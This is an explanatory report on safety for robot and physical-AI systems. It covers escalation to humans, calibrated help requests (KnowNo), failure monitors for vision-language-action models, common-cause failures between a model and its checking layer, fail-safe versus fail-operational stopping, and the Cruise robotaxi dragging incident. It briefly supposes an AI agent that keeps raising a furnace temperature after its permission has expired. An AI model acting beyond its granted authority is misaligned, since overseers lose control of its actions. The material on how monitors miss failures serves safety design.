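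*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* adds time as a factor. It defines a "recovery margin" as the remaining opportunity to correct a mistake. This margin depends on the patient's condition, whether staff can review and act in time, and whether enough reliable information is left to tell what went wrong. The idea also applies readily to robots. A cup sliding out of a gripper has a recovery margin of perhaps half a second, so a rule that sends the decision to a supervisor would be useless.

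A fair objection is that people's failures are often unrecoverable too. Nurses sometimes drop patients. If a robot did so half as often, keeping it off the ward because a drop can't be undone would lead to more injuries. Liu and Liu present their scheme as a conceptual framework that still needs testing. It seems most useful before anyone has good figures for how often the robot fails. Once a hospital has those figures, it would be hard to justify ignoring them if they show that the robot fails less often than people do.

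### A complete escalation path

An approval point covers decisions that the designers anticipated. The machine needs an escalation path for everything else. For example, a robot may be carrying a pot of hot soup through a care home kitchen when its cameras lose sight of a resident who was nearby.

The designers first have to define what triggers a request for approval. The trigger could be a lost camera view, an alarm from a runtime monitor, an instruction with more than one reasonable meaning, or a cook pressing a button. It shouldn't depend only on the model's uncertainty, since the worst errors may be those the model makes with confidence. It also has to come while the robot can still wait safely. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a monitor developed with Siemens that alerts an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

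The request must then go to a named person who has a deputy. The cook can answer a question about the soup, but a nurse is more likely to know whether the resident tends to wander. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that explores on its own while a remote operator supervises. The robot learns to send an alert only when help is likely to improve its progress, taking the operator's expertise into account.

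The person asked to approve an action needs to see the current camera image, the reason for the request, what the robot proposes to do and how long the decision can wait. They must also be able to reject every option on the screen. Otherwise, someone made to choose between two bad routes through a kitchen will appear to consent to one of them.

While the robot waits for an answer, it needs something safe to do. If it is standing in a doorway with a hot pot, the designers might have it put the pot on the nearest clear counter. For a humanoid, one common fallback is to stand with its arms at its sides. The Carnegie Mellon researchers warn that even this can be dangerous if the robot is holding an object, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people. Somebody therefore has to choose a waiting position that suits the task before the task begins.

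The machine should treat silence as a refusal. The request might go to the deputy after 30 seconds, and after two minutes the robot would abandon the task and leave the pot where it is. In a plant, a model that has proposed a new furnace temperature would keep the old one. Whether people can respond that quickly is a separate dispute.

Restarting needs its own rule. The model should not be able to clear its own alarm, and the person who restarts the robot should be able to see the whole area, which a remote operator looking through the same blocked camera can't do.

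Finally, the system records the sensor data, the model version, the options it offered, what the person saw and answered, and what the robot did next, with a time for each. The log will show, for example, if the resident never appeared on the nurse's screen. Liu and Liu want such records to be proportionate to the risk and to support fair accountability as well as learning.

### Turning uncertainty into a question

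The hardest of these parts to build is a trigger that makes the robot ask when the model is uncertain. A robot that asks too rarely makes avoidable mistakes, but people stop reading the questions if it asks too often. Language models' answers also tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that much of the later work builds on. In one example, somebody tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo records the probability the model gives each option.

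Those probabilities aren't reliable on their own, so KnowNo calibrates them with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It needs a set of test cases in which a person has marked the right option. The score of each case is

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. With N cases and a target error rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For 99 cases and a 10% target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest score.

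Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. An option then passes if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot puts it in the microwave. If they get 0.52 and 0.41, both pass and the robot asks which one the person meant. It also asks when no option passes.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 test cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th smallest test score, so the right option passes the threshold. The robot then either acts on that option or shows it to the person, who picks it. Mistakes can happen only in the other 10% of cases.

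This 90% is an average over all possible sets of 99 cases. With a single set, the true figure will usually lie between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, which makes them 99% confident of meeting the target. For tasks with several steps, they score each test task by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right answer, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

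In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, the robot completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo, against a target of 75%. Without help it completed 38%. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps. KnowNo asked less often than the other methods in the comparison, and would ask less with a better model. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, it still met its target for choosing the right plan but asked more often.

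The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New situations come from the same distribution as the test cases. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another.
- The person answers correctly.
- The text given to the model describes every relevant object.
- The robot can carry out the step it has chosen. In a test in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only about three-quarters of the tasks.

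The target error rate is a bigger problem for safety. A 10% error rate is fine for sorting toy food. But to guarantee an error rate of ε, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 test cases, which is 99 for one in a hundred and 999,999 for one in a million. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so a million would take about 3,750 hours at that rate. The method also counts all errors equally, so fetching the wrong soda counts as much as putting metal in a microwave, and the errors may be concentrated in dangerous situations.

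KnowNo measures how uncertain the model is between options, not how dangerous each option is. If the model is 95% confident that someone wants the boiling water poured now, the robot pours it. Calibrated questions can therefore supplement fixed approval points but can't replace them.

Asking also doesn't help when the robot lacks the skill to do the task. A person can tell it which bowl to use, but not how to hold a bowl that it keeps dropping. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same kind of calibration to separate these cases. The robot acts when one option is clearly right, asks when the instruction is ambiguous, and requests retraining when it isn't capable of the task.

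### Reading a coming failure from inside the model

A VLA can also fail after a clear instruction, for instance by missing its grip on the bowl. *SAFE* (2025) looks for signs of this in the VLA's internal features, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it produces an action. In one of the VLAs it examined, the features of failing attempts clustered in the same region whatever the task. A small network trained on successful and failed attempts computes a failure score from the features in less than a millisecond. When the score crosses a threshold, the system aborts the task or a person takes over.

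One measure of accuracy is how often a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. SAFE averaged 78% on simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on. On new tasks with a real arm, such as putting a knife on a plate, no method in the comparison exceeded 64%. The threshold again comes from conformal prediction, but here it limits only false alarms, not missed failures. On new tasks, the false alarm rate often exceeded that limit.

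Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to fix both weaknesses. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake became apparent, so that it would learn what precedes a failure rather than what follows it. The operator sets a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and the method looks for a threshold that satisfies both.

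It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets, and so returned none. An engineer then knows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. In the remaining runs, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these runs, and the target for catching failures held in 57% to 90%.

In tests on a real robot, VLA-TuG caught 47.6% of failures at or before their onset on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on a new one, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most 20%. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using this to decide whether the robot should stop, try again or hand over to a person. In one demonstration, the alarm came before the gripper missed a toy mushroom, and a correction let the robot pick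 it up.

Researchers still disagree about basic details such as the threshold for raising an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over the course of a task because failure scores change with time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) rejects this approach for tasks whose length varies a lot. It instead raises an alarm when either of two detectors finds a problem, one checking for erratic movement and the other for earlier signs of failure.

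### What an alarm is worth

An alarm just before a failure counts as a success in most of these tests, even if it leaves no time to prevent the failure. *PREFAIL* (2026), which is about robots that carry parts on a tray, addresses this with a dataset that marks the last moment when someone could have prevented each failure.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing by saving the state of a simulated robot throughout each attempt and restarting it from those points, more than 128,000 times in all, to find out when it could still succeed. One VLA failed 66 attempts by running out of time at step 220. If the robot simply carried on, only 14 of those attempts had any point from which it would succeed at least half the time, and the last such point typically came at step 44. If it first carried out a fixed recovery routine (freeze, put down what it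 holds, back away), 33 attempts had such a point, and the last one typically came at step 64.

A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress flagged 88% of the failures, but by the time it did, most of the attempts could no longer be recovered. The alarm came at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the timeout. At 20 steps a second, the rate in one of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations, that is a little over four seconds.

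The other problem was false alarms, which made the robot abandon attempts that would have succeeded and start again. By Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' calculation, one unnecessary reset cancelled the time saved by catching about 14 failures early, so the monitor was worth having only if it interrupted no more than 1% of successful attempts. It actually interrupted 7.25% of them. A detector modelled on SAFE did worse, interrupting 26.5% when the intended rate was 5%.

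Monitors may still be useful for safety, because the calculation includes only time. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. The break-even rate would then rise to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. A plant would presumably accept far more false alarms than that to prevent injuries. The difficult part is making the alarm come early enough.

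Improving how a system responds to a warning may now matter more than improving the warning. *Body and Soul* (2026) identifies recovery as the bottleneck, and cites an experiment in which a monitor predicted failures early but none of four interventions reliably improved the outcome. In the paper's own breakdown of failures, the robot had chosen the wrong target in 24% of cases and had lost track of the order of the task or of its progress in 19%. These figures are more encouraging for those who want people involved, because a person can often correct such a mistake, for example by pointing at the right cup.

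## Whether a separate safety layer can see the dangers that matter

Engineers trust a scanner wired to stop a robot because it is simple enough to check completely. Critics reply that such a simple device detects very little. It can measure how far away a person is, but it can't tell whether the robot beside them is holding a kettle or a sponge. A safety layer can miss a danger because its calculation leaves it out or because the calculation uses false information. Adding cameras and models to the layer helps with the first problem, but makes it more likely that the layer and the model it is supposed to check will receive the same false information.

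### Acting on a false picture of the world

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses the term silent failure for cases where a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. No program crashes and no sensor reports a fault, so nobody has a reason to intervene. The picture may be wrong because a sensor has drifted, something blocks the view, or the scene is unlike the training data. The formal definition also includes actions that the evidence was too weak to justify, so a robot that speeds through an aisle it can't see into has failed even if the aisle turns out to be empty.

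In the review's main example, a robot drives along a warehouse aisle at 1.2 metres a second. The distance it needs to stop safely is

d = v × τ + v²/2a + m

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it brakes (0.25 seconds), a its deceleration (1.6 metres per second squared) and m a safety margin (0.2 metres). This gives 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. Because of an obscured pallet, however, the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear aisle. It should slow down. At 1.0 metre a second it would need 0.76 metres and could carry on.

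The robot keeps its speed because its outdated map shows the aisle as clear. In Or's proposed framework, a separate layer runs seven checks before any command reaches the motors. The layer can then authorize, change or block the command, switch to a fallback, or pass the decision to a person. The table shows the results of the checks if the layer takes the old map as correct.

| Check | Question | Result in the aisle |
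|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Is the instruction acceptable? | Passes, because driving to a pallet is harmless |
| State | Is the information about the surroundings good enough for this movement? | Missing |
| Physical limits | Can the robot do this without breaking a limit or hitting something? | Passes, because the map shows no obstacle |
| Place and rules | Is the robot allowed here? | Passes if the aisle is open to robots |
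| Time | Will the movement stay safe over the next few seconds? | Passes unless the check includes the map's age |
| Fallback | What happens if the layer refuses? | Not needed, because nothing was refused |
| Record | Can someone reconstruct the decision later? | Shows an ordinary approval |

A barrier function wouldn't help, because it would calculate the remaining distance from the same map. The review proposes testing each command against every arrangement of the surroundings that is consistent with the evidence. If the map is ten minutes old, a pallet could be 0.8 metres ahead, so the layer would reduce the speed. The principle seems right, but the review reports no experiment to support it, and it lists as an open question how a system can determine whether its information is good enough for a particular movement.

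Safety engineers have a good answer to this example, which is to mount a scanner on the robot that measures the aisle directly and never uses the map. The scanner can't measure what is behind an obstruction either, but a fixed rule can treat everything out of view as occupied. The robot then slows down at every blind corner, which delays it but requires no judgement by a model. The warehouse case is therefore a much stronger argument against a safety layer that uses the model's map than against simple equipment with its own sensors.

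### When both layers make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* explains that if the model that moves a robot and the layer that checks it both use a camera view blocked by the same object, such as a pallet, the check may confirm the model's mistake. It suggests adding sensors, having the robot behave more cautiously when something blocks the view, and physically restricting the workspace.

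This is a common-cause failure, like the PLC program that passed its check because both contained the same error. An attacker can also cause such a failure. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that false signals sent to a laser sensor can impair obstacle detection, and that checks on the meaning of a plan may not catch the result.

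A simple calculation shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose a model issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the protection fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours. Now suppose that for a share s of the dangerous commands, the cause of the command also disables the protection. The accident rate becomes

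accidents per hour = c × (s + (1 − s) × p)

where c is the rate of dangerous commands and p is the protection's chance of failing in the remaining cases. With s at 5%, this is 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1 accidents per million hours. That is roughly fifty times as many as before. The table adds two variations and shows the result for a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

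| Commands that share a cause with the protection's failure | Protection otherwise fails | One accident every | Accidents a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 1,000 | 10 million hours | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 time in 1,000 | 196,000 hours | 10.2 |
| 5% | 1 time in 10,000 | 200,000 hours | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1 time in 1,000 | 910,000 hours | 2.2 |

Making the protection ten times as reliable hardly changes the number of accidents, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the shared cause. Reducing the shared cause from 5% to 1% prevents almost four accidents in five. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore buy a different kind of sensor before buying a better version of the same one.

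The 5% is an illustration, and the true share depends on the design. A laser scanner with its own power supply shares few causes of failure with a model that uses cameras. A filter like AEGIS, which depends on a vision-language model to identify the obstacle, probably shares many more with the VLA it corrects. Shared causes of failure therefore tend to reduce the layer's protection more as engineers enable it to recognize more kinds of danger.

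### What exact positions leave out

A safety layer can have correct information and still miss a danger that its calculation leaves out. Shan, Ma and colleagues (*WAtcher*, 2026) measured this in 400 simulated trials of two-armed robots doing jobs such as stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. They gave a conventional collision check the exact shape and position of everything in the scene, which no real robot has. The check calculated where each proposed action chunk would move the arms and rejected it if they would hit something.

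Trials with an unintended contact fell from 52 to 11, but trials in which the robot dropped or dislodged an object fell only from 56 to 49. The smaller improvement makes sense because a gripper that opens slightly too wide while carrying a mug follows the same path as one that holds it properly. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, makes the general point that many hazards arise from physical relations specific to the task rather than from collisions.

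Simple equipment could detect some of these hazards with the right sensors. A force sensor in the gripper can detect a mug slipping, and a thermometer can show whether the water is hot enough to scald. But each sensor detects only one danger, which someone must have foreseen.

### Whether knowing a danger means avoiding it

If outside equipment can't detect some dangers, developers could rely on the model to avoid them. That works only if a model that recognizes a danger also moves to avoid it. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested movement and reasoning separately, both in simulation.

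The movement test has 60 tasks in four groups: gripping an object by a safe part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds something in mid-air. Each group has three levels of difficulty, and the hardest contains situations left out of the training data, such as unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Breaking a safety rule ended an attempt at once and counted as a failure, so the success rate includes only tasks that the robot finished safely. The averages below give equal weight to every group and level.

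| Type of model | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA (four models) | 8% (OpenVLA) | 64% (π0.5) |
| VLA built on a world model (two) | 30% (UniVLA) | 53% (VLA-JEPA) |
| VLA with separate reasoning and action systems (two) | 53% (GR00T N1.5) | 57% (GR00T N1.6) |

The best and worst models were both standard VLAs, so the type of model mattered less than the individual model. Cui and colleagues attribute π0.5's lead to its training on web data and on planning the steps of a task. Even π0.5's success at gripping fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3% when objects lay in orientations it hadn't been trained on.

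Collisions made up a minority of the failures. At the hardest level of the test with hands, π0.5 finished 51.3% of its attempts safely and collided in 10.0%. In many of the other failures, the robot halted, moved back and forth until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner given exact positions succeeded in 87% of attempts and never collided. This supports using a separate safety layer, at least for collisions, because avoiding an obstacle is largely a solved problem once the system knows where it is.

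In the reasoning test, a model had to judge from a still image and an instruction whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same categories, respectively. The test measures refusals of dangerous instructions, so by itself it can't distinguish good judgement from a general tendency to refuse.

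No model took both tests, so the results show that models were unreliable at each, but not whether knowing a danger and avoiding it go together. The RoboHarm trials described earlier suggest that a model can do one without the other. A better test would have one model judge a scene and then act in it. *SafeStage* comes close to this by giving each of four robot models the ordinary instruction, then the same instruction with a general reminder about safety, then a version with a safety instruction written for that scenario. If the specific instruction doesn't change the movement, a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem. The benchmark also tests for "unsafe success", in which the robot completes the task dangerously.

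### Adding a vision-language model as a second watcher

A developer could also leave the VLA unchanged and have a vision-language model monitor it. The monitor would recognize the kettle, and it could use different cameras and come from a different company, so the two models should make fewer of the same mistakes.

Shan and colleagues tested ten general models in this role. In each of 300 questions, the model received the camera views, the robot's joint positions and a proposed action chunk, and estimated whether carrying out the chunk would be dangerous. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous chunks caught and the share of safe chunks allowed. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 73.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. In the questions about a knife and a person's hand, the models reacted to the presence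 of the knife and not to where the hand was.

The poor results were partly due to the format of the robot's commands, which were lists of joint targets. It is hard to work out from such a list where two arms will end up. With richer information and an example of each kind of danger, the best model reached 81.0%. A monitor at that level would still miss many dangers or interrupt much of the safe work.

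Smaller models did worse at a task that should have been easier. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, had three open models classify 34,912 moments from recordings of mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73%, only slightly better than the 71.6% a program would have scored by always answering "safe". None of the 96 configurations recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments.

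The models may have labelled some of those moments "potentially unsafe", which would still have been a useful warning. They are also small and no longer recent. But the correct answers depended mainly on distance, for example less than 0.35 metres from an obstacle for one of the robots, and a laser scanner with a fixed threshold can check that almost perfectly. A vision-language model is the wrong tool for measuring distance, and a developer who replaced the scanner with one would lose protection.

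Delay is another limitation, as Li and colleagues point out for safety checks in general. The warehouse robot needs 0.25 seconds to react and 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 seconds to brake, so a warning must arrive at least one second before the collision. If the watcher takes a second to respond, it must detect the danger in an image taken at least two seconds before the collision.

Slow monitors are more useful for checking plans, because the robot hasn't started moving yet. RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots controlled by language models against safety rules suited to the context, reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. This is encouraging evidence that an outside layer can deal with semantic hazards when the danger is apparent from the plan. Checking a plan to pour tea, however, wouldn't show whether someone's hand will be in the way when the robot starts pouring.

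A small network trained on dangerous examples is better than a general model at checking the movement itself. Shan and colleagues tested their checker, Safe-Guard, with a world-action model, which produces the robot's actions and predicts video of what will happen. Safe-Guard estimates the risk from the proposed chunk of actions, the current images and the predicted outcome. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away a short distance and the model proposes something else. After three rejections in a row, the simulated robot makes a protective stop.

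Safe-Guard scored 94.2% on the same 300 questions and adds 32 milliseconds to each decision. In the 400 simulated trials, it cut the share with a dangerous event from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering the robot's task success rate. Trials with a dropped or dislodged object fell from 56 to 25. By subtraction, about 18 trials still had an unintended contact, compared with 11 for the geometric check. Each method was better at one type of hazard, which is a good reason to use both. *SafeLoop* (2026), which also uses a learned risk predictor, reduced hazard rates by 56% to 75% across several VLAs.

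False alarms seem manageable when the response is this mild. Safe-Guard wrongly rejected 10 of the 200 safe chunks in the benchmark. At about one chunk a second, that would mean a false alarm every 20 seconds, but many of the questions were deliberately difficult. With a real arm and no obstacle, it raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs. The checker was weaker on tasks outside its training, where its balanced accuracy dropped to 75.9% and it reduced dangerous trials only from 29.8% to 17.3%.

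Safe-Guard also shares much with the model it checks, including the cameras and the predicted video. Replacing the video with predictions from a separately trained model lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 87.6%. The separate model may still be the safer choice, because a fault in a shared part can cause serious harm by making the model and its check fail together.

Safe-Guard may share some mistakes with the robot's own model. It caught 92.5% of the dangerous chunks in a large test set, but 82.0% of those that the robot's model proposed during the trials. Shared mistakes would produce a gap like this, but the gap doesn't prove them, because the two tests used different versions of the checker and had different false alarm rates.

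### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Most of these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the mix of dangers. We lack data on how often robots at work hurt people, or nearly do, by type of hazard. If almost all of these events are arms and vehicles striking people, scanners and force limits address the main problem, and the critics' concerns apply only to rare cases. But a layer that measures only distance and force would miss many of the dangers if scalds, cuts and falling objects are common.

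Injuries alone would accumulate too slowly to sort into types. Suppose robots injure somebody once every million operating hours and nearly do so a hundred times as often. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would then produce two injuries and 200 near misses a year. Stanford Law School argues that near misses matter as much as completed incidents because they reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone.

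For each event, investigators would also need to find out whether the safety layer had correct information at the time. That would replace the illustrative 5% with a measured figure. The robot's own log wouldn't be enough, because it records a silent failure as an ordinary approval. They would need a separate source, such as a ceiling camera that neither the model nor the layer uses.

To test whether a separate safety layer is worth having, a company could install one on half of its otherwise identical robots. The measures Or suggests would suit this comparison: the share of dangerous commands the layer interrupts, the share it interrupts in time, and the share of safe commands it interrupts. Collecting these figures would be fairly easy in factories but harder in homes, because few families want a camera in the kitchen. Yet semantic hazards are probably most common in homes, because of hot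 drinks, medicines and small children.

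## Whether stopping is always safe

In most designs, the machine stops when a scanner, a safety filter, a model or a person detects a danger. Traditional machine safety treats standstill as the safe state. A press or a bolted-down arm rarely hurts anyone while it is still, and it can stop without any information about what went wrong. Critics argue that some machines are more dangerous when they stop than when they keep going.

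*Beyond Fail-Safe* (Bhanot, 2026) compares fail-safe software with fail-operational machines. Fail-safe software halts when it detects an error, which is fine for a web page that a user can reload. A fail-operational machine keeps enough control after a fault to go on moving safely, using either the parts that still work or a backup set.

### Four machines that can't simply stop

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting their power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.8), compared with the 5 joules of the 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre a second in the earlier example. Freezing the joints under power doesn't always help either, because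 a robot in mid-stride has to put its raised foot down first.

When a stop cuts power to an arm on a fixed base, brakes on the joints hold the arm in place, but a gripper that needs power to stay closed drops whatever it is carrying, such as a casting or a pot of hot oil. Designers can prevent this by using a gripper that a spring keeps shut. Stopping is also the wrong response if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, because the hand stays pinned until the arm backs away or goes limp. For a surgical arm that has lost track of its surroundings, however, Bhanot recommends freezing in place, since any unintended movement could injure the patient.

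A chemical reaction continues after its controller stops. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 kilograms of liquid, each kilogram needs 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 50 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature rises by 50/(1,000 × 2) = 0.025 degrees a second, or 1.5 degrees a minute. It then rises faster, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. Process engineers therefore give each valve a fail position, which a spring pushes it into when it loses power or compressed air. The valve that feeds in chemicals closes and the one for cooling water opens. No spring can keep the stirrer turning for an hour, so it may need backup power.

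A car that brakes from 65 miles an hour to a stop in its lane may cause a crash behind it or block an ambulance. Developers of driverless cars often program them to pull over instead and come to a stop in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk needn't be minimal.

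### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over while she was still underneath it.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The times below come from Exponent, except those for the remote assistance, which come from Koopman's reconstruction.

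| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

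The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a serious collision, and otherwise to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It chose between these responses by estimating where the impact had occurred, using the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The laser sensors that supplied those positions could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact and chose the milder response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software didn't treat its position as an acceptable place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact estimate or the map had been right.

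Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed, but it responded to a collision that hadn't happened. This silent failure, of the kind described earlier, affected the safety response itself. One camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car came to rest. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

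A cruder check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was holding back the left rear wheel, so it rotated differently from the other wheels. This difference put the car into a fault state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves. Koopman also thinks a short wait for remote help would have been justified, even if it blocked traffic. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to widely publicized incidents in which its cars had stopped and blocked San Francisco streets. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors, so Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light,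 which makes their admissions about the pull-over more credible.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a failing sensor on an open road. Right after a collision, whether it is safe depends on where the injured person is, which is hard to establish because the car's body blocks its sensors' view.

### What a machine can do instead

Engineers have several alternatives to a plain stop, and each relies on different parts of the machine.

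| Response | Example | What must still work | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A car with a dirty camera | Steering, brakes and some of the sensors | The car keeps moving towards something it can't detect |
| Hold position under power | A surgical arm that has lost its camera view | Motors and joint sensors | The arm keeps pressing on someone it has trapped |
| Lower the load | An arm carrying a casting | Arm, gripper and a view of the surface below | The load comes down on a hand |
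| Finish the current step | A humanoid with one foot in the air | The controller that began the step | The step was the danger |
| Move to a defined resting place | A car that pulls over | Nearly everything, including the map | The machine hits or drags a person |

Going to a resting place requires the most from the machine, so it is a poor choice when the fault has affected the sensors or the map. Cruise similarly ranked its cars' faults by how well the car could still drive. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had completely lost its main driving system stopped in its lane. The ranking covered faults in the car, and on the night of the collision the software detected none until the wheel speeds diverged.

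Bhanot proposes a stronger response as evidence of a fault builds up. In an example program, a fault score rises by 1.5 points a second while a sensor reports an error and falls by 1 point a second when it doesn't. At 3 points the car slows, for example to 35 miles an hour, and doubles its following distance. At 6 points it pulls onto the shoulder. A plastic bag that covers the sensor for three seconds therefore only slows the car, while a shattered camera makes it pull over after four seconds. This avoids overreacting to brief faults, but at 65 miles an hour the car covers 58 metres in the two seconds before it starts to slow.

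### An approved exit for every action

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, proposes that engineers define an approved exit, a planned way of ending an action early, for the physical actions of autonomous robots. These actions need exits because they are not atomic, which in computing means happening either completely or not at all. For example, a robot can be interrupted halfway through moving a pot.

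Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a fault or a hazard from withdrawn permission. Suppose a supervisor cancels an order while a robot is carrying a bracket. Nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, so the robot can put the bracket in a tray at normal speed. If its wrist sensor had failed, the same movement might be unwise, and if someone's hand were in the way, the robot wouldn't have time for it. An action can also be safe but unauthorized. For example, an AI agent might keep raising a furnace's temperature within safe limits after the agent's permission has expired.

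A robot exiting a task keeps moving after it has lost permission for that task, so someone has to approve the exit beforehand. Gill-Lakhowal wants a record of who approved it. Some actions, such as pouring boiling water, have no acceptable exit, so the decision to perform them has to be made before they start. Liu and Liu's recoverability criteria also imply this.

Many plants already have exits of this kind. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as making paint or medicines, divides a recipe into phases that an operator can hold, restart, stop or abort. PackML applies similar ideas to packaging machines, so that machines from different makers respond to the same commands. PackML calls normal operation Execute, and a machine can leave that state in four ways:

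| Command | Typical reason | Resulting state | Way back to Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | A problem elsewhere, such as no parts arriving | Suspended | Usually automatic once the problem has gone |
| Hold | A problem in the machine, such as a low glue tank | Held | The operator fixes it and ends the hold |
| Stop | Someone ends production | Stopped | Reset, then start |
| Abort | A serious fault | Aborted | Clear the fault, reset, then start |

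When the machine leaves Execute, it passes through a transitional state, such as Holding or Stopping, in which it carries out the exit before reaching the resulting state. The standard defines these states, but the machine's engineers have to program what happens in them. For example, one palletizing program from the robot maker Motoman responds to an abort by checking whether the gripper is holding parts. If it is, the robot releases them at a reject station and then returns to its home position. An exit can also fail. In PackML, a fault during Stopping leads to Aborting, and the plant may lose a whole batch as a result.

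Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to verify that such exits cover what an autonomous robot does. This is easier for a PLC program, because it has a list of steps and an engineer can write an exit for each one. A VLA has no such list, but its engineers could define exits by the robot's condition, with one for an empty gripper, one for an ordinary load and one for a hot load.

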